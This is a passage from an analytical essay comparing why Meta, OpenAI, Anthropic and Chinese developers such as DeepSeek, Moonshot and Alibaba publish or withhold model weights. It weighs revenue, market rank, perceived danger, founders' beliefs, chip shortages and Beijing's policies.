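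The rank explanation predicts that Meta will be willing to publish Wonder once it has a stronger model and other developers' free models have nearly caught up. If Meta keeps Wonder private long after that, danger or sales will look like the better explanation.

### Zuckerberg's beliefs and the rivalry with China

Zuckerberg's essay gave a different reason for returning to open weights. He argued that the worst danger from AI is control by one government or a few companies, and that people will be safer if everyone has access. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an interview and summary published with the essay, he said that centralisation worried him more than the specific risks others were discussing. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world. He urged the US government to remove obstacles for American developers, including limits on training data and distillation, instead of restricting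 Chinese models.

Zuckerberg's essay took a more favourable view of openness than his July 2025 letter, so his opinion may have changed. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had made a similar argument in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in July, before the August release. But when Meta closed Muse Spark in April, it said it hoped to open later versions, so the intention to return to open weights came months before the essay. He may have held this view all along, but in that case it cannot explain why Meta closed the model.

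The essay also has an obvious commercial use. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* argues that Zuckerberg publishes such essays to serve the company's purposes, in this case by answering a public backlash against AI and Meta's practices. That suspicion is reasonable but does not show he is insincere. Meta's handling of Wonder is better evidence of how much the belief matters.

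If Zuckerberg wanted above all to keep power over AI from concentrating, he should have published Wonder's weights. In September he told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models without releasing them. A month later Meta released Wonder only as a product that it controlled. The release was technically consistent with his statement, because customers can use Wonder and he was criticising models that nobody outside a laboratory could use. He had also said in the interview, "It's not that everything we do is open source either". But because his belief allows both private and open weights, it can't be used to predict which Meta will choose.

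Rivalry with China explains the timing better, because Meta's August announcement came soon after Kimi K3 and the July debate over restricting Chinese models. By offering an American alternative, Meta could both win developers and ask Washington for help. But if Meta wanted to have the world's best open model, it also had reason to publish Wonder, which it kept private. According to Kitson, Wang said he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed it. That fits the aim of making Meta's models a global standard better than the aim of denying technology to a rival country.

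Kitson also links the release to the European exemption for open-source models. The exemption is unlikely to have been decisive, because the model is probably too large to qualify and its commercial limits might also disqualify it.

### What Meta said had changed

In his essay, Zuckerberg gave a simpler reason for the change. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing, "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", the company would resume releasing some open models. He was describing a change in what Meta could build, and did not say he had been wrong to close Muse Spark.

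That reason fits the order of events. In April the new unit had one good model, so publishing it would have given away everything the unit had achieved. By October it had several, and Meta could publish one while selling access to better ones. The reason also fits Wang's statement that month that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, because of both safety and performance.

The return to open weights was therefore a smaller reversal than it seemed. In the Llama years, Meta published the weights of its best current model. It has since published weights again, but not those of its best current model since April 2026. The end of the older policy most needs explaining, and it came as Meta's models were improving and the company was preparing to sell access to them. The models' higher rank and the new revenue both explain it well, and they are hard to separate because the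 same investment in the new unit produced both. Measured danger may have added to the case for closure in April, but it was rising when Meta decided to open Spark 1.2.

Zuckerberg's control and Meta's advertising business stayed the same through both reversals, so neither can explain them alone. They may help explain why Meta publishes anything now. Meta gets most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away an older model, and Zuckerberg likes open models.

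## OpenAI and Anthropic: same business, different records

Meta's rank and its plans to sell AI changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are alike in most of the ways that the competing explanations treat as important. Both are based in San Francisco, sell access to leading models, are subject to the same government and are targets for the same spies and criminals. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. These similarities cannot explain differences in the two companies' security and openness.

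OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in openness than their reputations suggest. From November 2019 to August 2025, OpenAI published no new language model weights, though it did publish weights for other kinds of model, such as its speech-recognition model Whisper. So for most of Anthropic's existence, both companies kept the weights of every new language model private. Their policies diverged when OpenAI published gpt-oss and Anthropic published nothing comparable. We need to explain why OpenAI, which began with a promise of openness, stopped publishing its language model weights, and why it later published some again while Anthropic published none.

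### A promise with conditions

In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. Donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish every model it built.

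OpenAI's founders were already privately discussing limits on openness. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 email in which Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. That November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

The clearest statement came three weeks after the launch. Musk forwarded the other founders an article arguing that open AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the worry that if AI improved extremely fast, and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough computers to build the unsafe one. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that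 everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied, "Yup".

Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's lawsuit, the main text of its post quoted the email but left out that clause. The omission matters because other emails also point to recruitment as a motive. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Google had far more money and researchers, but OpenAI could offer scientists a cause and the freedom to publish. This is how a latecomer would behave under the rank explanation.

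By 2018 some of those involved with OpenAI thought its openness was helping Google, the leader, instead. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He wrote that if OpenAI kept publishing its research, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk called this "exactly right". A developer that is behind may lose little by publishing a model but a lot by publishing a method, a distinction that also applies to Google DeepMind's papers.

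In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter that made the 2016 reasoning public. OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anthropic's later practice closely matches this description.

### What the Musk trial settled

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and his deputy of secretly turning it toward profit. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed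 his claims, including one against Microsoft.

The verdict therefore established nothing about motives. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises in order to enrich themselves. The emails are more useful, but they need careful reading because litigants chose many of them to support their case, and most of the writers were trying to keep a rich and impatient donor on their side.

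Sutskever made the case for secrecy more than four years before OpenAI's first product, so the founders were considering it before they had anything to sell. Their early openness was not purely a matter of principle, since they expected it to help them hire.

### GPT-2, when there was nothing to sell

OpenAI first withheld a language model on 14 February 2019. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write a coherent page on a familiar subject about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, such as writing misleading news, impersonating others online and producing spam. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and was not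 sure it was right.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing a version with 345 million parameters and giving selected partners the two larger ones to study. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman 2019), the pauses between versions allowed OpenAI to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI published a version with 774 million parameters and said the full model would follow in a few months unless it found signs of misuse. It published the full model in November.

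Revenue does not easily explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-2, because it had no product that the model's weights could undercut. A month later, OpenAI was still telling the public that it would focus on new technology, "not commercial products". It said this while announcing OpenAI LP, a new "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing and had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit.

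OpenAI's free release of the full GPT-2 suggests that it had not withheld the model to protect future sales. A supporter of the revenue explanation could point out that Altman was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment in March 2019, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product* also quotes a post in which OpenAI said it would license some of its technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. But OpenAI released the full model four months after Microsoft's investment. If it had been protecting future sales, it should have become less willing to publish the model once an investor was paying for the right to sell such technology.

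Rank explains OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 somewhat better. GPT-2 had beaten the previous records on several language tests, and OpenAI wrote in May that other groups' growing ability to build similar models had influenced what it released. This fits the rank explanation, which predicts that a company will withhold a model while it leads and publish it once others are close. But that explanation depends on what a leader could charge, and OpenAI was charging nothing. Perceived danger is the simplest explanation of both the delay and the eventual release. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had published the full weights because it had not seen significant misuse.

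Three of the seven people who wrote the February post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to help found Anthropic.

### GPT-3 and the first product

In June 2020, fifteen months after disclaiming commercial products, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and did not release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights. An API also let OpenAI approve customers one by one and cut them off for misuse, whereas it could not take back a published model.

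GPT-3's size explains why customers might want an API, but not why OpenAI withheld the weights, since a company can offer both. That leaves revenue and misuse as reasons. Concern about misuse had also led OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-2's full weights by nine months, but it has never released GPT-3's.

OpenAI's later judgment makes misuse an even weaker explanation for keeping models private that long. In its 2024 comment to the US government, it wrote that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky". Its strongest model then was GPT-4, and GPT-3 was four years old and weaker than several free models. OpenAI could still argue that control helped it stop misuse. It and Microsoft had recently found and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which they could not have done if the hackers had run copies on their own machines. But that argument applies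 to nearly any useful model, and OpenAI gave up this control over gpt-oss when it published the weights in 2025.

Anthropic was in much the same position in 2024, when Daniela Amodei doubted that its technology would do great harm if others had it. The wish to sell access is a better explanation than danger for why both companies kept their models closed that year.

### Why GPT-4 cannot separate the motives

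OpenAI became more secretive in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's test results at length but left out its size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI planned to share more detail with some outside advisers, who would help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

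OpenAI was equally likely to withhold GPT-4's recipe whether it cared only about competition or only about safety, because a rival could have used the recipe and so could a reckless or malicious group. Its silence is therefore no evidence for one motive over the other. OpenAI's rank and its founders' beliefs would also have led us to expect silence. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Habibi used, while the best earlier result was 75.2%, and Sutskever had expected since 2016 to share less as AI improved.

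We could separate the motives if OpenAI had withheld a fact that would help competitors but not criminals, or the reverse. The nearest example is GPT-4's carbon footprint, which OpenAI also withheld. That figure wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but a rival could use it to estimate how much computing power the model had needed. Withholding it is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was motivated by competition.

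Sutskever's interviews that week are better evidence. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that Sutskever gave competition as the main reason and described safety as a reason for the future. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This admission is more believable because a company that wanted to look responsible would have put safety first. Vincent also raised the possibility that OpenAI feared lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever answered that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

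When Vincent asked why OpenAI had moved away from sharing its research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected it to be obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But his 2016 email shows that he had planned almost from the start for OpenAI to become less open, so his position had changed less than he made it sound.

### The wrong side of history

Less than two years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted him. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman answered questions on Reddit. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), a user asked whether he would consider publishing research. He said that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the highest priority. He also praised DeepSeek's model and predicted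 that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years".

Sutskever, the OpenAI founder most firmly against open-sourcing, left in May 2024. In March 2025 Altman announced an open model. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that in July he still wanted more safety tests before releasing it.

OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 under a licence that allowed commercial use. OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the larger model nearly matched its paid model o4-mini on important reasoning tests and could run on a single high-end chip.

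To test the safety of the larger model, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, on biology and cybersecurity data, and produced versions that no longer refused requests. Even with OpenAI's own training tools, these versions did not reach its "High" danger threshold. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method. OpenAI had recommended tests of this kind to the US government in 2024, before it had an open model to defend. The results explain why OpenAI felt able to publish gpt-oss, but not why it wanted to, since it could have built and tested a small open model in any of the previous five years.

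OpenAI's public explanation for the release was largely political. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) called AI models a form of "soft power" and said that open ones would give undecided countries a reason to build on American technology instead of that of authoritarian states. It also said that the release supported the White House's new AI Action Plan, though OpenAI had made a similar argument to the White House in March, before the plan existed. But worrying that countries would adopt Chinese models made sense only after R1, because no earlier Chinese model had been worth adopting.

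Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release of gpt-oss "clearly a strategic response" to open competitors and noted that OpenAI declined to compare the model with Chinese open models. She also quoted the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that OpenAI had deliberately designed it with only publicly known components, so that it could release a useful model without revealing the techniques behind its paid ones.

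The table shows what each explanation would have predicted for these four decisions. The beliefs column is based on Sutskever's view that OpenAI should share less as AI improved.

| Decision | Revenue | Rank | Perceived danger | Sutskever's belief | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publish | Withhold, then publish as others catch up | Withhold until the risk looks small | Share somewhat less | Withheld for nine months, then published |
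| GPT-3, 2020 | Sell access | Sell access while ahead | Withhold until the risk looks small | Share less | Sold access and never published |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Keep the recipe secret | Keep the recipe secret | Keep the recipe secret | Keep the recipe secret | Kept the recipe secret |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Publish only what costs few sales | Publish a model no better than free ones | Publish if it passes tests | Publish nothing | Published a weaker model after tests |

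Rank comes closest to fitting all four, although it doesn't explain well why GPT-3 stayed private after free models overtook it. OpenAI may have seen no reason to release it, and the same may be true of Anthropic and its old models.

### Anthropic under the same pressures

DeepSeek's R1 reduced Anthropic's lead over free models as well as OpenAI's. Dario Amodei responded that January with an essay calling for stricter controls on chip sales to China, and Anthropic published no weights. Competition with DeepSeek therefore explains well when OpenAI released gpt-oss, but not why the two companies responded differently.

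Anthropic is more secretive than OpenAI in some ways and more open in others. It publishes a great deal of research on how models work and fail, and in 2025 it released free tools for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Outsiders can use these tools on competitors' open models, such as Google's Gemma, although Anthropic had not released the weights of its own models. It also scored higher than OpenAI on the 2025 transparency index.

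This mixture does not conflict with Anthropic's commercial interest. Safety papers reveal little that a competitor could sell, and they attract researchers and reassure customers. OpenAI also publishes safety research, probably for some of the same reasons. The free papers are weak evidence that Anthropic acts on belief, although they match what its founders helped write into OpenAI's early policy.

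Anthropic's refusal to publish even a small model is better evidence that it cared about more than revenue and reputation. OpenAI had shown that a company selling access to its models could release a capable open model, test it against deliberate misuse and keep its main business. Anthropic could have done the same with a weaker Claude. It could also have signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, as OpenAI did, with almost no harm to itself. A company that cared only about those things would probably have signed.

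The belief explanation is also plausible given the companies' history. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about its direction, and Sutskever, another opponent of open weights, left in 2024. Over several years OpenAI lost many of the people most likely to object to releasing a model like gpt-oss, and a good number of them went to Anthropic. The companies could therefore have ended up with different beliefs even though both grew out of the same group.

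But the GPT-2 episode shows that those beliefs did not always rule out open weights. Three of Anthropic's future founders signed a policy under which OpenAI published the full model once the danger looked small. Amodei's public position in 2026 did not rule out harmless open models either, so something else must stop Anthropic from publishing one. It may be a stronger, unstated version of the belief, such as a reluctance to speed up the AI race by giving competitors anything to build on. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, for roughly that reason.

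Different customers may also explain the companies' different records. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, and these businesses are the best able to run a free model themselves or pay a hosting company to do it. OpenAI also sells an API, but it has a huge consumer business in ChatGPT, whose users pay for a finished app and would rarely think of downloading weights. A small open model would therefore put a larger share of Anthropic's sales at risk.

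OpenAI also had reasons for openness that Anthropic lacked. It had promised openness at its founding, and its name drew jokes when it kept models closed. In 2025 it was defending itself in court against the accusation that it had betrayed its founding promise. The lawsuit gave it an incentive to release a free model it could point to, though no email or testimony shows that this influenced gpt-oss.

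The two companies differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot settle which difference mattered most, but a change at one of them would help. If Anthropic came to earn most of its money from consumers and still published no model weights, the customer explanation would look weak. The belief explanation would also look weak if Anthropic published the weights of a small Claude model soon after a free rival had taken a large part of its API business.

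The companies' security postures are much more alike. Both tightened their controls within about two months of each other in 2025, Anthropic with its ASL-3 standard and OpenAI with its limits on staff access. Both have valuable private weights, have models approaching similar danger thresholds, and face the same likely thieves. These shared conditions can explain the similarity, whatever their founders believe about openness.

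## Chinese developers: policy, scarce chips or commercial need

Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they also publish the weights of their best ones. A common explanation is that conditions in China favor openness. The Chinese government encourages open source, American export controls keep Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and many foreign customers hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company. Chinese developers also undercut one another on price, so selling access earns them little.

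Chinese developers have behaved differently under these national conditions, so the conditions alone don't explain their choices. DeepSeek has published its main models throughout, Moonshot kept its flagship models private until 2025, and Alibaba has alternated between publishing its largest models and keeping them private. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have some closed models and some open ones.

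### What Beijing has encouraged

The Chinese government supported openness before today's language models existed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 plan for AI development, where it referred to sharing technology in general. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

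Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Xi's speech as a very direct commitment to open source. Webster is more cautious, because Xi next called for security and control, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI emphasizes development and security equally. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

Beijing has a fairly clear motive for supporting open models. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) explains that free Chinese models could lead other countries to build on Chinese AI technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. According to RedMonk, China also helps to subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI investment fund. Subsidised developers can better afford to give models away, but Alibaba still keeps its best model private.

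The dates also count against policy as the main cause. The 2017 plan was already in force when Moonshot started in 2023, yet the company kept its flagship models closed for two years. Xi's speech came a year after Kimi K2. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on the day of the speech, and DigiChina's editors call the release "seemingly coordinated" in a *Forum* of specialists' comments on the event. This suggests that Moonshot values official goodwill, but it is evidence about the launch date, not about the decision to publish.

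Policy better explains what Chinese developers are free to do. Webster points out that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risks acceptable.

### How a chip shortage makes openness cheaper

A developer that keeps its weights private answers every customer request on its own chips, which it also needs to train its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their chips, including chips that American rules stop Chinese companies from buying.

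An example with invented numbers shows why this makes publication cheap. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing power and the developer can spare only 40. With private weights, it sells 40 units and turns away the rest. Now suppose it publishes the weights and other hosts take half of the customers. The remaining demand is 50 units, which is still more than the developer can serve, so it sells 40 as before. A developer with enough chips for everyone would have lost half its sales. In general, publication reduces the amount sold only if hosts take a share of customers larger than

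1 − *S*/*D*

where *S* is what the developer can serve and *D* is total demand. In the example that share is 60%.

Kimi K3 came close to this situation. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It published the weights a week later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few customers own machines that can run such a model, so hosting companies usually run it for them.

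The example leaves out that competing hosts would push prices down, so the developer would earn less on each unit even if it sold just as many. Moonshot dealt with this through its licence. K2's licence required only that commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. *Kimi's Tightrope*, from the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects), reports that K3's licence calls for commercial agreements and that American companies have signed them. Moonshot can therefore earn money from chips it does not own. The newsletter warns that these contracts also give Washington leverage over Moonshot, because sanctions would bar Americans from doing business with it.

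The chip shortage cannot be the whole explanation. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before Moonshot existed, yet Moonshot's Kimi was a closed and very popular chatbot in 2024. Moonshot may have kept it closed because openness eases a shortage only if other companies have spare chips. Kimi's early users were probably mostly in China, where other hosts faced the same shortage. K2 and K3 attracted customers abroad, where hosts could buy the chips they needed.

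Both Washington and Beijing contribute to the chip shortage. Trivium China says Beijing takes a "hard line" on imports of Nvidia's chips, and thinks the government puts long-term development ahead of a sprint to build the best model.

### Distrust abroad and low prices at home

A foreign company that uses a Chinese developer's API sends its data to that developer, but it can keep the data out of China by downloading the weights or using a host in its own country. Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* argues that companies and governments increasingly want models that they can audit and run themselves, and says that Moonshot publishes its work to earn trust, attract talent and get independent validation. Cathay Capital has invested in Moonshot and so has reason to present the policy favourably, but customers' behaviour supports its argument. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most-used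 models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese models with open weights.

Downloading a Chinese model does not remove every reason to distrust it, because, as Webster notes, some political discipline is built into the weights and remains whoever runs them. Distrust matters less to a company that sells mainly to Chinese customers, which may be part of why Alibaba can keep a flagship model private.

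Competition inside China reduces the value of keeping model weights private. DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024, when it offered its V2 model so cheaply that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices. When every rival sells access for little more than the cost of running the model, a developer gives up little by publishing its weights. Prices fell quickly elsewhere too. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months.

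On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla records as the first such increase for an open model. A developer that can raise its prices that much has more to lose by publishing its weights. DeepSeek had already published V4 by then, so whether it publishes the weights of its next flagship will test how much low prices mattered to its openness.

### What Liang Wenfeng said before R1

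In July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology publication 36Kr that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly. He said a company's lasting advantage is its staff and what they learn. He described publishing as more a matter of culture than of business, since researchers take pride in having others build on their work, and said DeepSeek would not become closed. He also said the company's problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem.

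Liang's statement is better evidence of belief than Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026, because Liang made it before his company's circumstances changed. After January 2025 DeepSeek had the best-known model in China and could have withheld its successors, but it kept publishing them.

Liang also had the money to act on his belief, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded, paid for DeepSeek's early work. The company did not depend on access fees, so the revenue explanation predicts the same choice. Liang's remarks about staff also suggest a practical motive, since a company that publishes its work can recruit researchers who want credit for theirs. Belief and independent funding together explain why DeepSeek has been so consistent, but DeepSeek's record alone is not enough to separate their effects.

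### Same country, different choices

The table applies the revenue and rank explanations to six decisions by companies under the same government. National conditions favoured openness in every row.

| Decision | Revenue predicts | Rank predicts | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek after R1, 2025–26 | Open, because it had other money | Open, because it trailed the American leaders | Published |
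| Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, 2023–25 | Private | Private while Kimi was ahead of its rivals | Kept private |
| Moonshot's K2, July 2025 | Private | Open, after losing ground | Published |
| Moonshot's K3 and K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Private, unless it cannot serve the demand | Private, because both were well ahead of most free models | Published, K3 with a stricter licence |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Unclear: it sells both access and cloud computing | Open, because it was no better than a free model | Kept private |
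| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Unclear, for the same reason | Private, if it is as good as Alibaba claims | Kept private |

Moonshot's change in 2025 is the best evidence that a developer's market rank affects its openness. *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave*, a news report on K2, reports that users flocked to Kimi in 2024 for its search functions and its ability to analyse long texts. Moonshot's standing fell after DeepSeek released its low-cost models. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI?* (2025) reports that Moonshot began releasing models after DeepSeek's rise, and that K2 helped it regain momentum. The founder, the government and the main product did not change. Moonshot may also have copied DeepSeek because it now thought the tactic worked, since R1 had just shown how much attention a free model could win. The dates fit both this explanation and a loss of rank.

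A developer's rank explains releases much less well in 2026, when Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro although both were close to the best closed models. The chip shortage fits these releases better, because Moonshot had more demand than it could serve.

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3-Max private, though it was no better than a free model, also suggests that a developer's capacity to serve customers affects whether it releases its models. A company that can serve its own customers loses more by letting others serve them. Alibaba's cloud business can serve many more customers than Moonshot can, and Alibaba also seems to have had access to chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of a New York Times report that another company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

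So each company's computing power seems to matter more than the national chip shortage. This is tentative, because outsiders do not know how many chips either company can use.

Alibaba's cloud business does not explain its switches between open and closed releases. If free models bring customers to its cloud, Alibaba should publish its best one, and in the summer of 2026 it nearly did. According to RedMonk, it released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the full version, with 2.4 trillion parameters, under one that restricts commercial use. A few months later it kept Qwen4-Max private. Its business had not visibly changed, but Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claimed the new model rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the claim is right, how the model ranks against its rivals is the likelier reason for the latest switch.

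### Controls on people

Chinese developers publish models that anyone in the world can copy, while the government restricts the travel of the people who build them. Some AI engineers at private companies have had to report foreign trips for some time, and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The controls became much stricter in 2026:

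- **Early 2026:** informal travel restrictions began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.
- **May:** Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel. Some had to hand their passports to their employers.
- **15 September:** new State Council rules took effect. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the government can now bar people from leaving if they break rules on technology exports and endanger "industrial or technological security".
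- **Late September:** Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary, adds that this was not a general ban and that nobody outside knew how many families it covered.

State agencies impose the overseas travel curbs on AI talent, and employers help carry them out. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's May report, says that officials choose people by their importance to the country and not just by seniority or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms, but extending the curbs to private companies is new.

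Limiting researchers' travel is compatible with publishing model weights because DeepSeek's researchers know things that the weights do not reveal, such as which experiments failed and what the company plans to build next. A foreign competitor could learn these things by hiring them. DeepSeek was the most consistently open of the three developers and also the first to face the travel limits.

Beijing had already seen talent and technology leave another way when Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the deal, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily a response to Manus, so the case is weak evidence that incidents lead to tighter security.

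The view that governments decide is much better supported for the travel limits than for openness. Chinese officials chose these limits on staff, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own. The travel limits are therefore weak evidence about the Chinese companies' own security.

The controls may also make openness less useful for attracting researchers, which is part of why Liang and Moonshot's investors value it. ThePrint warns that engineers with global ambitions may now have to choose earlier between staying and leaving, which would make recruitment harder.

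### Beijing considers limits on releases

In June and early July 2026 China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the discussions covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making it an offence under national security law to steal or leak AI technology. Any limits on foreign access might apply only to future models.

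The Straits Times found a hint of how such limits could work in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court, which summarised a May discussion where legal experts proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced models would need a security review, and the government would keep the most sensitive models from public release or allow them only inside China. In late July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

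The reason for these plans bears on which of the rival explanations is right. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern while the models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models neared the frontier. That would be a version of the explanation that postures depend on perceived danger. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies is unsure whether officials worry about dangerous models or about losing know-how, and the limits under discussion would address either concern.

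Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict releases, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to China is more likely to do so. That threat had not appeared by August, and a joint American and British assessment had by then rated the offensive hacking abilities of leading Chinese models as significantly behind. Moonshot has since removed cyberattack material from the training of K3.1 Pro, one of the few safeguards available to a developer that publishes its weights.

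Beijing had not publicly imposed limits on open releases by early December. Moonshot published K3 weeks after the reports of the talks, and K3.1 Pro followed in November. Of the companies at the talks, Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, but Z.ai apparently released GLM 5.3, which RedMonk counts among the summer's open models, after the talks took place. Alibaba's decision could be a sign of official pressure, but it had also withheld Qwen3-Max a year earlier, when nobody had reported any such talks.

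### If computing power grows scarcer

Chinese developers have got round the export controls partly by renting American chips in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large rentals of this kind. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

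Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said that the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from the American government and American rivals.

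These developments will test the explanations, because a worse shortage has different effects under each:

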